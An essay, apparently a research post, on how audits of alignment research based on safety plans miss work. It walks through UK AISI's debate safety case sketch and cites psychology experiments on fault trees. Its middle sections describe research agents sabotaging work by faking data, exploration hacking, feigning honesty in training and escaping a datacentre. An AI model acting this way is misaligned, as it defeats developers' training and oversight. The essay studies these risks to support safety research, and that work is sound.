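# Blind spots of audits that check alignment research against existing safety plans

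## What is an audit of alignment research coverage?

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend and not cause serious harm. It includes training methods, ways of monitoring a system in use, tools for reading a model's internal workings, and mathematics about how goal-directed systems behave. The failure it tries to prevent is called misalignment. Google DeepMind's safety plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though the model has information showing they are wrong.

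Researchers divide alignment research into agendas, lines of research that each have their own problem, method and account of how they would help. One agenda, debate, addresses the problem that people cannot easily judge the answers of a system more capable than they are. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, whose verdict decides their reward in training. This is meant to help because true claims should be easier to defend than false ones, so the training should favour honesty. Agendas have no sharp boundaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual index of the field, groups papers by similar methods, similar aims or the same circle of people. Agendas also vary in size. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* (2026) counts two or three full-time researchers on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme, and about fifty on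 the British programme Safeguarded AI.

A coverage audit is a systematic check of which needed alignment research is under way and which is missing. Funders want one because they have more money than good proposals for the research that is needed. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. One of its grantmakers writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that many critical gaps have drawn no good applications. A funder in that position has to know what research to ask for, because choosing the best applications it receives would leave those gaps unfilled.

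O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expert Survey* that without a ranking of priorities, researchers, especially newcomers, will drift towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing methods. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that it is hard to see from inside any one project when one research problem must be solved before another can be solved or its solution used. Researchers therefore choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that the whole effort may depend on.

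### Three kinds of checklist

To say that research is missing, an auditor needs a list of the research that should exist. The three kinds of coverage audit differ in where that list comes from.

A plan-based audit takes its list from an end-to-end safety plan or from a safety case. An end-to-end safety plan describes the steps from today's AI to a safe outcome with very powerful AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Safety cases come from older industries, and AISI borrows its definition from a UK defence standard. For each step of the plan or claim in the case, the auditor checks whether anyone is doing the research it depends on. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems far beyond today's, so researchers write sketches with hypothetical details and gaps. *An alignment safety case sketch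 based on debate* (2025) lists identifying the most crucial missing evidence as one purpose of sketching a case, and AISI's alignment team looks for research gaps this way.

A taxonomy-based audit sorts existing work into research areas and looks for thin or empty ones. O'Brien and colleagues started from recent literature reviews and listed 105 areas in 20 categories. They then asked 53 experts to rate the areas they knew by importance and by how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. The survey measured the demand for research but not the supply, so a full audit would also have to count who works on each area.

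A threat-model-based audit starts with threat models, which are descriptions of how particular harms from AI would come about. The auditor lists several of these, or the core problems behind them, and asks which research addresses each. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the web edition of the annual index, lists 13 core problems and counts the research agendas that address each one. The counts range from 29 for goals that generalise badly to new situations to none for the worry that a sufficient plan may be too complex for people to check.

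"Plan-based audit" describes a practice more than an established method, since it has no manual and no agreed way of scoring. AISI's team comes closest to doing it formally, and people do it informally whenever they read a plan and ask who is working on the next step. Anyone who wants to assess the argument that such audits inherit the blind spots of their plans has to piece it together from the plans themselves, reviews of the field, and critics of both.

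### One small field, audited three ways

Suppose that the whole field consists of 40 researchers and five agendas. The agendas exist; the headcounts and the plan are fictitious.

Twenty people work on control, the design of protocols that get useful work out of an AI system even if it is trying to subvert them. Twelve work on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Four work on debate. Two work on agent foundations, a search for exact definitions of concepts such as agency and abstraction. The last two work on multi-agent theory and use game theory to predict what groups of AI systems will do.

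The plan concerns one careful developer, six months ahead of its nearest competitor, whose models go on writing out their reasoning in readable language. It has three steps:

- *s*₁: get research work out of the first highly capable AIs without trusting them.
- *s*₂: check AI-written research that people cannot judge unaided.
- *s*₃: establish whether the AIs are trustworthy enough to take over.

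The plan ends at the handoff, when AIs take over nearly all safety research and strategic decisions from people.

Three auditors now review this field, each using a different list. All of them consider an item thinly covered if fewer than five people work on it.

| Agenda | Researchers | Step of the plan | Research area | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | *s*₁ | Containment and monitoring | A model deceives its overseers |
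| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 12 | *s*₁ | Containment and monitoring | A model deceives its overseers |
| Debate | 4 | *s*₂ | AI-assisted oversight | A model deceives its overseers |
| Agent foundations | 2 | none | Theory | none |
| Multi-agent theory | 2 | none | Multi-agent systems | Obedient AIs do harm jointly |
| No agenda | 0 | *s*₃ | Interpretability | A model's goals fail in new situations |

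The plan-based auditor reports that *s*₂ is thin and *s*₃ is empty. This is valuable to know because nobody in the field is working out how to tell whether an AI deserves the trust that the handoff requires, and neither of the other lists includes that task. The taxonomy-based auditor finds four of the five areas thin or empty, with nobody working on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The list of areas doesn't show which of the four matters most. The third auditor, using the list of threats, finds that only two people study harm from several obedient AIs and that nobody studies goals that fail in new situations. That auditor's list has no place for agent foundations either.

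The plan-based report would read exactly the same if the four people in agent foundations and multi-agent theory quit, or if their number rose to four hundred.

### Steps, assumptions and what the report cannot contain

Some notation helps explain why. A plan has a set of steps, *S*, which rest on a set of assumptions, *A*. In the toy plan, *S* = {*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃}, and *A* contains three assumptions: *a*₁, that a careful developer leads; *a*₂, that the lead is six months; and *a*₃, that the models' reasoning stays readable.

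The auditor maps each agenda *r* to the steps that it serves. Call that set *m*(*r*); it may be empty. If *n*(*r*) is the number of researchers on the agenda, then the coverage of a step *s* is

*c*(*s*) = the sum of *n*(*r*) over every agenda *r* with *s* in *m*(*r*),

and the report is the set of steps with too little work,

*G* = { *s* in *S* : *c*(*s*) < *t* },

where the threshold *t* is 5 in the toy field. A real auditor would use judgement as well as headcounts, and might demand more people for a harder step. Neither refinement affects the main point, which is that *G* contains members of *S* and nothing else.

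A step that matters only if some part of *A* is false cannot appear in *G*. For example, a planner who relies on *a*₃ has no reason to include a step for reading a model's intentions from its internal workings. If models stopped reasoning in readable language, that step would become urgent, but nobody in the toy field is working on it and the plan-based report has no entry for it.

The DeepMind plan sets out its *A* with unusual care. Shah and colleagues state their background assumptions and what each implies for their approach. For instance, they assume that general AI capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power grow gradually. They infer that their methods need not withstand arbitrarily capable systems, and that they can prepare for the next several increases in scale and defer the rest. This is a sensible way to set priorities if the assumption holds.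 But if an auditor took *S* from this plan, *S* would not include methods that must work at the first attempt after a sudden jump.

A planner can reduce the problem by writing branches into the plan. For example, the branch "If *a*₃ fails, do *s*₄" adds *s*₄ to *S*, so the auditor will check it. But branches take effort to write, and planners can't write them for assumptions they haven't noticed.

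*G* also omits unmapped research, which is existing or possible work that corresponds to no step of the plan in use. For such work *m*(*r*) is empty, so it adds to no step's coverage, which is why the departure of four researchers did not show up in the audit. The audit could list the agendas that map to no step, but I think this would be a partial fix at best. The list would omit research that nobody has started, and it would not show whether an unmapped agenda is valuable but neglected or a waste of time.

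Some funders already pay for work of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a grant fund that AISI created. OpenAI argued that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", and that some research should matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund had £27 million in total and made its first grants to 60 projects, the UK science ministry (DSIT) reported in its release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

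A blind spot is useful research whose absence an audit cannot report because the audit's checklist has no item for it. Each case needs an argument that the research is useful, since research can fall outside a plan without being valuable. If the toy plan is right, for example, the four researchers outside it might do more good by moving to *s*₃.

### Four blind spots

Some blind spots come from who the plan expects to act. A plan for a single developer has steps for that developer, but none for problems that arise between several developers, states or AI systems. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough 2026 plan for a leading AI company, assumes that the company is responsible and willing to take very costly actions to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Research that would help if the leading company were reckless, or if five companies shared the lead, may need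 different steps.

In the same roadmap, the leader has a lead time of one to twelve months. Lead time is how long the leading developer or country can spend on safety before a competitor catches up. A planner with six months will leave out a five-year research programme, but a planner with ten years might make it a top priority. Both could be right about their own scenario, yet auditors who used their plans would give funders different lists of gaps.

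Plans also cover a limited period. The roadmap's detailed strategy for people runs up to the handoff, after which those inside the leading project "will no longer need an overall strategy". It sketches several ways things might go from there, but a problem that becomes pressing only after the handoff is unlikely to have its own step in the plan.

The remaining research matches no step in a safety plan, regardless of the actor, lead time or endpoint. The most likely example is foundational research, which develops basic concepts and theory not tied to one technique or system. It may help a little with many steps, or with a step that nobody can formulate until the theory exists.

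In the notation, the actor and the lead time belong to *A*, the endpoint determines where *S* stops, and *m*(*r*) is empty for research without a step. The causes can overlap. For example, multi-agent theory is missing from the toy plan because the plan has only one developer, and perhaps also because many of the AI systems the theory concerns would arrive after the handoff.

### Blind spots and stated exclusions

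A planner can also leave research out on purpose and say so, as Shah and colleagues do. They distinguish four areas of risk and address two of them, misuse and misalignment. They set aside mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without the information that it is doing so, because they expect ordinary safety engineering such as testing to work about as well as it does against human error. They also set aside structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing any single one would not have prevented. These risks often need tailored solutions and new norms or institutions, which they think a developer is badly placed to supply. They leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work.

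A critic may reject any of these reasons. For example, they could reply that a company unable to build institutions can still do technical research on how AI systems interact, and Shah and colleagues themselves say that much of their technical work will bear on structural risks. But a critic can argue with a stated reason, and a funder who disagrees with it knows what to fund elsewhere, whereas a blind spot comes with no stated reason.

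Other checklists also have acknowledged gaps. O'Brien and colleagues omit governance and sociotechnical research, and acknowledge that their two-year horizon disadvantages slower work. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to find neglected work across AI safety. He covered only advocacy about extinction risk and the effects of AI on animals, explaining that others with more expertise were already looking for neglected technical ideas. AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the list for the Alignment Project, covers some fields in far more detail than others. AISI attributes much of the difference to where its staff and collaborators have worked so far, tells readers not to take it as a sign of importance, and invites proposals from outside the list.

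In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) asks AI companies to publish detailed plans so that outsiders can criticise them. His own draft plan assumes that there will be no major breakthrough in alignment techniques, that the basic design of AI systems won't change and that no developer will be willing to stop racing. For each assumption, auditors can ask what research would be worth doing if it turned out to be false.

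A plan's stated exclusions can still become blind spots in an audit. If an auditor copies the steps of the DeepMind plan into a spreadsheet but leaves out its discussion of scope, the report will have no line for structural risks and no note explaining why. A funder who sees only the spreadsheet cannot tell whether structural risks were left out deliberately or by mistake.

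## How does a plan-based audit find gaps?

The fullest real example is the agenda that AISI's alignment team published in May 2025. The team believed that no known technical method would reliably keep AI under human control beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes how the team planned to find and fill the gaps. It would take a promising proposal for aligning AI, work out what a developer would have to establish before relying on it, and pay people to do the missing work.

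### From a proposal to a list of problems

The team starts with a proposal, such as debate, and sketches the safety case a developer would need to use a system trained that way. The main claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes in a particular setting. The team divides this into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps dividing until a proof, an experiment or some other evidence could support each one. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

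A gap appears where a claim has no evidence or a defeater has no answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, AISI's worked example, leaves two evidence boxes blank, and several other boxes describe evidence that nobody has yet produced. AISI argues that people can check a detailed sketch for gaps more easily than a general argument, even if the details are guesses.

The team then restates each hole as a problem that a specialist could solve without understanding the whole safety case, ideally using the terms of an existing field such as theoretical computer science. Finally, it looks for specialists who don't yet work on alignment and funds them. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, AISI describes the aim as directing resources to a "systematically mapped out set of problems".

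### What debate is meant to do

Debate addresses a problem usually called scalable oversight, which is that people cannot easily judge the work of a more capable system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change and another, the critic, looks for faults in it. Suppose the critic objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI goes through the function step by step. One step calls a software library, and the critic disputes what the library does. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation is for a different version. A human judge can then settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the program.

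AISI's sketch applies this training to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Their worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data. To rely on it, they must defend four claims:

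- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, with few exceptions.
- The agent's error rate stays low once it is in use.
- The agent cannot do serious harm with the few errors that remain.

### The research each claim needs

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it can't strengthen a move the model never tries. A model could exploit this by deliberately avoiding some strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument it wants to hide. Its scores would level off and training would look finished, even though the debater was still withholding that argument.

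The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee to defend the claim about training. This is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. AISI's team doesn't know how to get such a guarantee and calls this a major gap. One of its ideas is to freeze one debater and train the opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing close to its best. The team's belief that exploration hacking is the main thing that could go wrong at this stage is "mostly a hunch", and this is one of the two blank boxes.

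The claim that good play means correct answers has several problems. The best known is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. For example, a dishonest debater might assert that a very large product of two primes is itself prime, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and assert that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of the ten assertions is false. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers, so the honest debater can't say which assertion is false, and can't win.

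Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with this. One debater, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. The prover's reward depends on the size of this error, so obfuscation earns it very little.

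The new rules are useful only for stable arguments. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, then the claim that most studies find the drug works has ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of 100 subclaims is false has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can be enough to make it fail. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes it less useful but not less safe. AISI's team did not know how to show that the relevant research questions are stable, so it left the other box blank.

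Debate also relies on human judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but a systematic error on some kind of question would reward the same wrong answer every time. The team expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice.

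The claim about behaviour in use could fail under distribution shift, when a system meets situations unlike those in its training and may behave differently. A system might also have answered honestly in training only so that its developers would not change it. To address these problems, the team proposes that debates about the agent's work continue while it is in use and that the developer regularly retrain it on the results.

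This helps only if the agent can't do much damage before the next round of retraining, so the claim about remaining errors depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. To use invented numbers, if sabotage takes 50 bad actions and an agent with a 1% error rate takes 1,000 actions per session, the agent would take about 10 bad actions in each session. That is too few to succeed, even if each is as harmful as the agent can make it, as AISI's team assumes. But five sessions would be enough if the agent could coordinate across them, which is why the datacentre is reset. The argument fails if a single bad action could cause a catastrophe. The team expects it to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and lists these high-stakes uses as an open problem.

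### Advantages over a list of topics

A list of topics might include interpretability, but the debate sketch gives it a specific job, which is to help find inputs on which a model would behave badly even though it has behaved well on the inputs seen so far. AISI's team calls this eliciting bad contexts. A researcher can see why the job matters: a method that finds such inputs could reveal exploration hacking, and ruling out exploration hacking would support the claim that training has worked. The researcher also knows when to stop, since the job doesn't require a full account of how the network operates.

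Researchers can also use the sketch to see what they may assume. People who design debate rules can assume that someone else will solve the problem of bad contexts, and people who work on exploration can assume a mostly trustworthy reward. If either assumption fails, it is clear whose results are undermined. For instance, a model that explores thoroughly is no safer if the reward favours wrong answers.

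The team thinks that most of its problems can be worked on in parallel, and that the problems already identified are enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. Where one problem holds up others, the sketch shows the dependency, so an auditor can give that problem more weight than it would get as one item on a list.

This gives a finer picture than a headcount. In the toy field of 40 researchers, four worked on debate. A count by topic would be the same whether they divided these problems among themselves or all worked on obfuscated arguments. In the second case, an auditor with the sketch would notice that nobody was studying human error.

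Researchers have since worked on some of these gaps. The agenda asked for models trained to hack exploration, so that people could test countermeasures on them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) cites the debate sketch as one reason for studying the problem. It found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning can do so, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing exploration if they have enough information about their training. Researchers can now produce and measure exploration hacking, which had been a theoretical worry, but these results don't provide the guarantee that the safety case needs.

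Progress on obfuscated arguments has been less smooth. The proof that the new debate rules work had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three of the paper's authors, at UC Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has a corrected theorem. Specialists can contribute in this way more easily when the missing piece is a theorem with stated assumptions than when it is an area called "scalable oversight".

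*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have departed from the way safety-critical industries use safety cases. In those industries, a safety case is a tool for thinking about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have tended to write arguments that justify a system once it exists. An auditor who looks for holes in such a justification may miss hazards that the justification leaves out. The debate sketch does include a side-claim that the team has identified every relevant way the agent could cause harm, to be supported by threat modelling and expert input. The sketch names research sabotage, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and escape from the datacentre, but works through only the first.

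### If the team had started somewhere else

AISI's team began with claims about honesty because many routes to large-scale harm from misaligned AI involve deception, and because honesty is easier to define and check than most other things people want from an AI. The team looks for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some property, given enough data, training time and other resources. It thinks tests on today's models are too weak to rely on alone, and that a complete proof about a finished model is probably too hard.

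These choices shape the list of holes, which includes many questions about equilibria, error rates and convergence because an asymptotic guarantee needs answers to them. The agent in the debate sketch answers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research but none that involve value judgements, so the sketch doesn't cover how an AI should answer those. The team recognises that honesty is not enough, since an honest researcher can still be wrong. It lists the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem, but only as one broad entry, compared with a page of detailed entries on debate.

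A commenter on the agenda who didn't expect debate to succeed made a related point. They were glad that the team had still found broadly useful subproblems, but noted that one could also ask what would make learning from human feedback or model-based reinforcement learning work. In the latter, an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. Each question would presumably lead to a different list of subproblems. Someone who started from model-based learning might need to know, for example, how to direct an agent's plans towards a concept inside its learned model, a problem that isn't in the debate sketch.

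The commenter also sorted the team's problems into two categories, theorems about debate and attempts to define fuzzy notions exactly, and thought a third was missing. Some notions may be too large to define before using them. Researchers would then have to study how an AI could safely build them up from simpler beginnings or take them from what another system has learned. The commenter's example was systematic human error, because in a sufficiently detailed model of a person it is hard to say which errors are not systematic.

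In its reply, AISI's side accepted the two categories and agreed that some results should be useful independently of debate. On human error, it proposed avoiding the definition by assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. The debate rules could then check whether errors on that fraction, placed in the worst possible way, would reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they would. It conceded that this is still a big assumption about people, though weaker than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

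This answers the example well, because nobody would need to know in advance where human judgement fails. It is weaker on the commenter's general point, because the proposal treats human error as another problem about debate rules and doesn't explain how an AI might acquire notions that people can't define. The missing category did not get its own entry.

Pfau (2025), a member of AISI's team, had earlier expressed the hope in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that replacing debate with another method of scalable oversight would leave the same subproblems important. If so, the choice of debate matters less than it seems. This is plausible for some of the subproblems. Unexplored strategies are a concern for any method that trains an AI by reinforcement, and systematic error is a concern for any method that uses human judgement. But obfuscated arguments and stability are tied more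 closely to methods that break a question into parts. Replacing debate with another way to supervise AI is also a small change, so it gives little evidence of what the team would have found if it had started from multi-agent theory or agent foundations, the two agendas that matched no step in the toy plan.

### What AISI went on to fund

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The year before, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A single list of problems could therefore influence a large share of the field's funding.

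The Project's list went well beyond debate. AISI allowed any project on preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or on designing systems that do not attempt them. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of AISI's list, includes consistency training, which rewards a model for giving answers that fit together when nobody has labelled the right ones, and better reward models, which stand in for human judges during training. AISI explains why each problem matters and separates established subproblems from questions on which it knows of no earlier work. The list thus keeps some of the benefits of a safety case without tying every problem to a claim in one. The original interest in guarantees persisted, however. On the Project's website, AISI quotes a supporter who describes its approaches as seeking "provable guarantees of alignment".

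In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI claims that it deliberately focused on areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". The short post doesn't explain how AISI judged this. To check the claim, a funder would need some measure of existing work and its value.

The grants partly support the claim. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited full proposals from 101 applicants, and the 60 winning projects are in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. According to DSIT, the winners come from eight countries.

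One grant went to Scientist AI, a project by the non-profit LawZero to build a system that makes and checks hypotheses openly and has little agency. AISI's team had already named it in May 2025 as another agenda that aims at something close to honesty. Another grant went to economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT. They will study how the rules and incentives around AI systems affect the systems' behaviour, and how developers could shape that behaviour by choosing what a system remembers or forgets. No claim in the debate sketch requires that work, so an auditor with only the sketch would have had no reason to ask for it.

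AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026. It now says on its website that the Project is closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Several of the people behind the agenda have moved to a different way of choosing research. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, founded a non-profit called Resolution with Pfau, others from the alignment team, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. The founders write in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They plan a research portfolio that includes scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory and agent foundations, and they invite anyone who knows of a promising area they have missed to contact them. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*,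 they report a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

The portfolio can include work that the debate sketch did not call for, and the founders expect progress in one area to help the others. Learning theorists, for example, might work out which debate equilibria practical training can reach. But no safety case determines what goes into the portfolio. The founders say its final contents will depend on which research directors join, so an area with no available leader could stay empty even if it is important. They also want every approach to offer principled grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, and to make heavy use of automated research, whose dangers *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines. Work that does neither would need other funding.

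## Do people notice what a framework leaves out?

An auditor who takes a checklist from a plan can add to it. In the toy field, for example, the auditor could remember that the plan has nothing on groups of AI systems and note the gap. The commenter on AISI's agenda did something similar by pointing out a missing category of problem. The case against plan-based audits therefore depends on the psychological claim that people who work from a given structure tend to overlook what it leaves out. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to estimate probabilities.

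### The car that won't start

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top, with broad causes below it and more specific causes below those. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether changing the structure of a tree for a car that fails to start would change people's estimates. The same researchers describe the experiment and its main figures in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

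One group of students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounted for. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

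Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "other", 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition and 5.1% to mischief. A group whose tree lacked those last three branches should have put 46.8% under "other", but it put 14.0% there. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches, with the battery's share rising from 26.4% to 43.2%.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave | Share of the needed rise |
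|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The last column divides the actual rise in "other" by the rise that would have accounted for the missing branches. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and the rise they needed to make is based on 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since they made 41% of the needed adjustment, compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still missed more than half of the adjustment. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar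 pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not fully adjust either.

Some of the adjustment may not reflect any awareness of missing causes. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* shows that people's estimates lean towards an equal split among the categories they are given, perhaps because they start from equal shares and adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so "other" could rise after pruning even if nobody thought of a missing cause. This tendency has held up fairly well. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated earlier experiments on it with 603 Americans and judged the replication mostly successful, though with weaker effects. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records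 the outcome as mixed.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the original result: availability, ambiguity and credibility. If the explanation is availability, the missing causes don't come to mind, so an auditor with the toy plan would not think of multi-agent theory. If it is ambiguity, people think of a missing cause but assign it to one of the remaining branches, so the auditor might count multi-agent theory as a kind of control research and report it as covered. If it is credibility, people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, so a plan from a respected laboratory could produce worse audits than an anonymous draft because fewer people would question its list.

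In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. Someone who reads a short list of research gaps might likewise conclude that less work remains in the field.

### What happens when "other" is spelled out

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggest that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If *H* is one hypothesis, *A* is the alternative, and *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each, then

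judged *P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)].

Unpacking a hypothesis, or breaking it into named parts, usually raises its support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the named branches of a tree of car problems have a total support of 9 and "all other problems" has a support of 1. People would give "other" a probability of 1/10. If someone then lists what "other" contains and its support rises to 4, the probability becomes 4/13, or about 31%, although nothing about the car has changed.

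Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

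Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. These outcomes cover every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%. They added up to 164% because each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about, even though the doctors could hardly have been unaware that the man might live for a longer or shorter time.

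The wording of a list can also change what people do. In another of these experiments, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and headache. Of those who saw only sinusitis named as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who also saw four more serious possibilities. The students' task is closer to a funder's, since a funder has to decide what to pay for and doesn't usually write down a probability for each research area.

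Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference and listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". They may have thought about the three diseases instead of more common causes of death. Support theory, as Tversky and Koehler first stated it, can't explain the lower estimates.

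In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people in total and found that, overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples in a question were diverse. In one question, people judged how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". In another version, the named cities were Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. If this applies to audits, an auditor who illustrates an "other research" line with three kinds of interpretability may draw readers' attention to interpretability and away from everything else the line is supposed to cover.

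### Design fixation

An auditor looking for a blind spot has to think of something new to put in a category, which is different from estimating the category's size. Research on design fixation is closer to the auditor's task. David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term in 1991 for designers' blind adherence to a limited set of ideas. They asked designers, working alone, to come up with ideas for a car bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of the designers also saw a picture of an existing solution.

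Designers who saw the picture tended to copy its key features, including bad ones that the researchers had deliberately added, some of which contradicted the instructions. They did so even when the researchers had told them to avoid particular features. Engineering academics who teach design also show fixation and only partly notice it in themselves.

Later experiments on fixation have had varying results, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task and the example. Still, Jansson and Smith's result suggests that if auditors have just read a plan with a step for control research and are then asked what else the field needs, they may propose more kinds of control research instead of something the plan leaves out. Telling them to "think outside the plan" might not help much, since similar instructions did not stop the designers from copying.

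### The Nimrod safety case

Engineers have also missed serious dangers in real systems. Slovic and colleagues collected several cases, including a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, which were supposed to be independent. But the cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. An inspector could have ticked off every system on a checklist and still missed the danger, because it came from the cable layout they shared.

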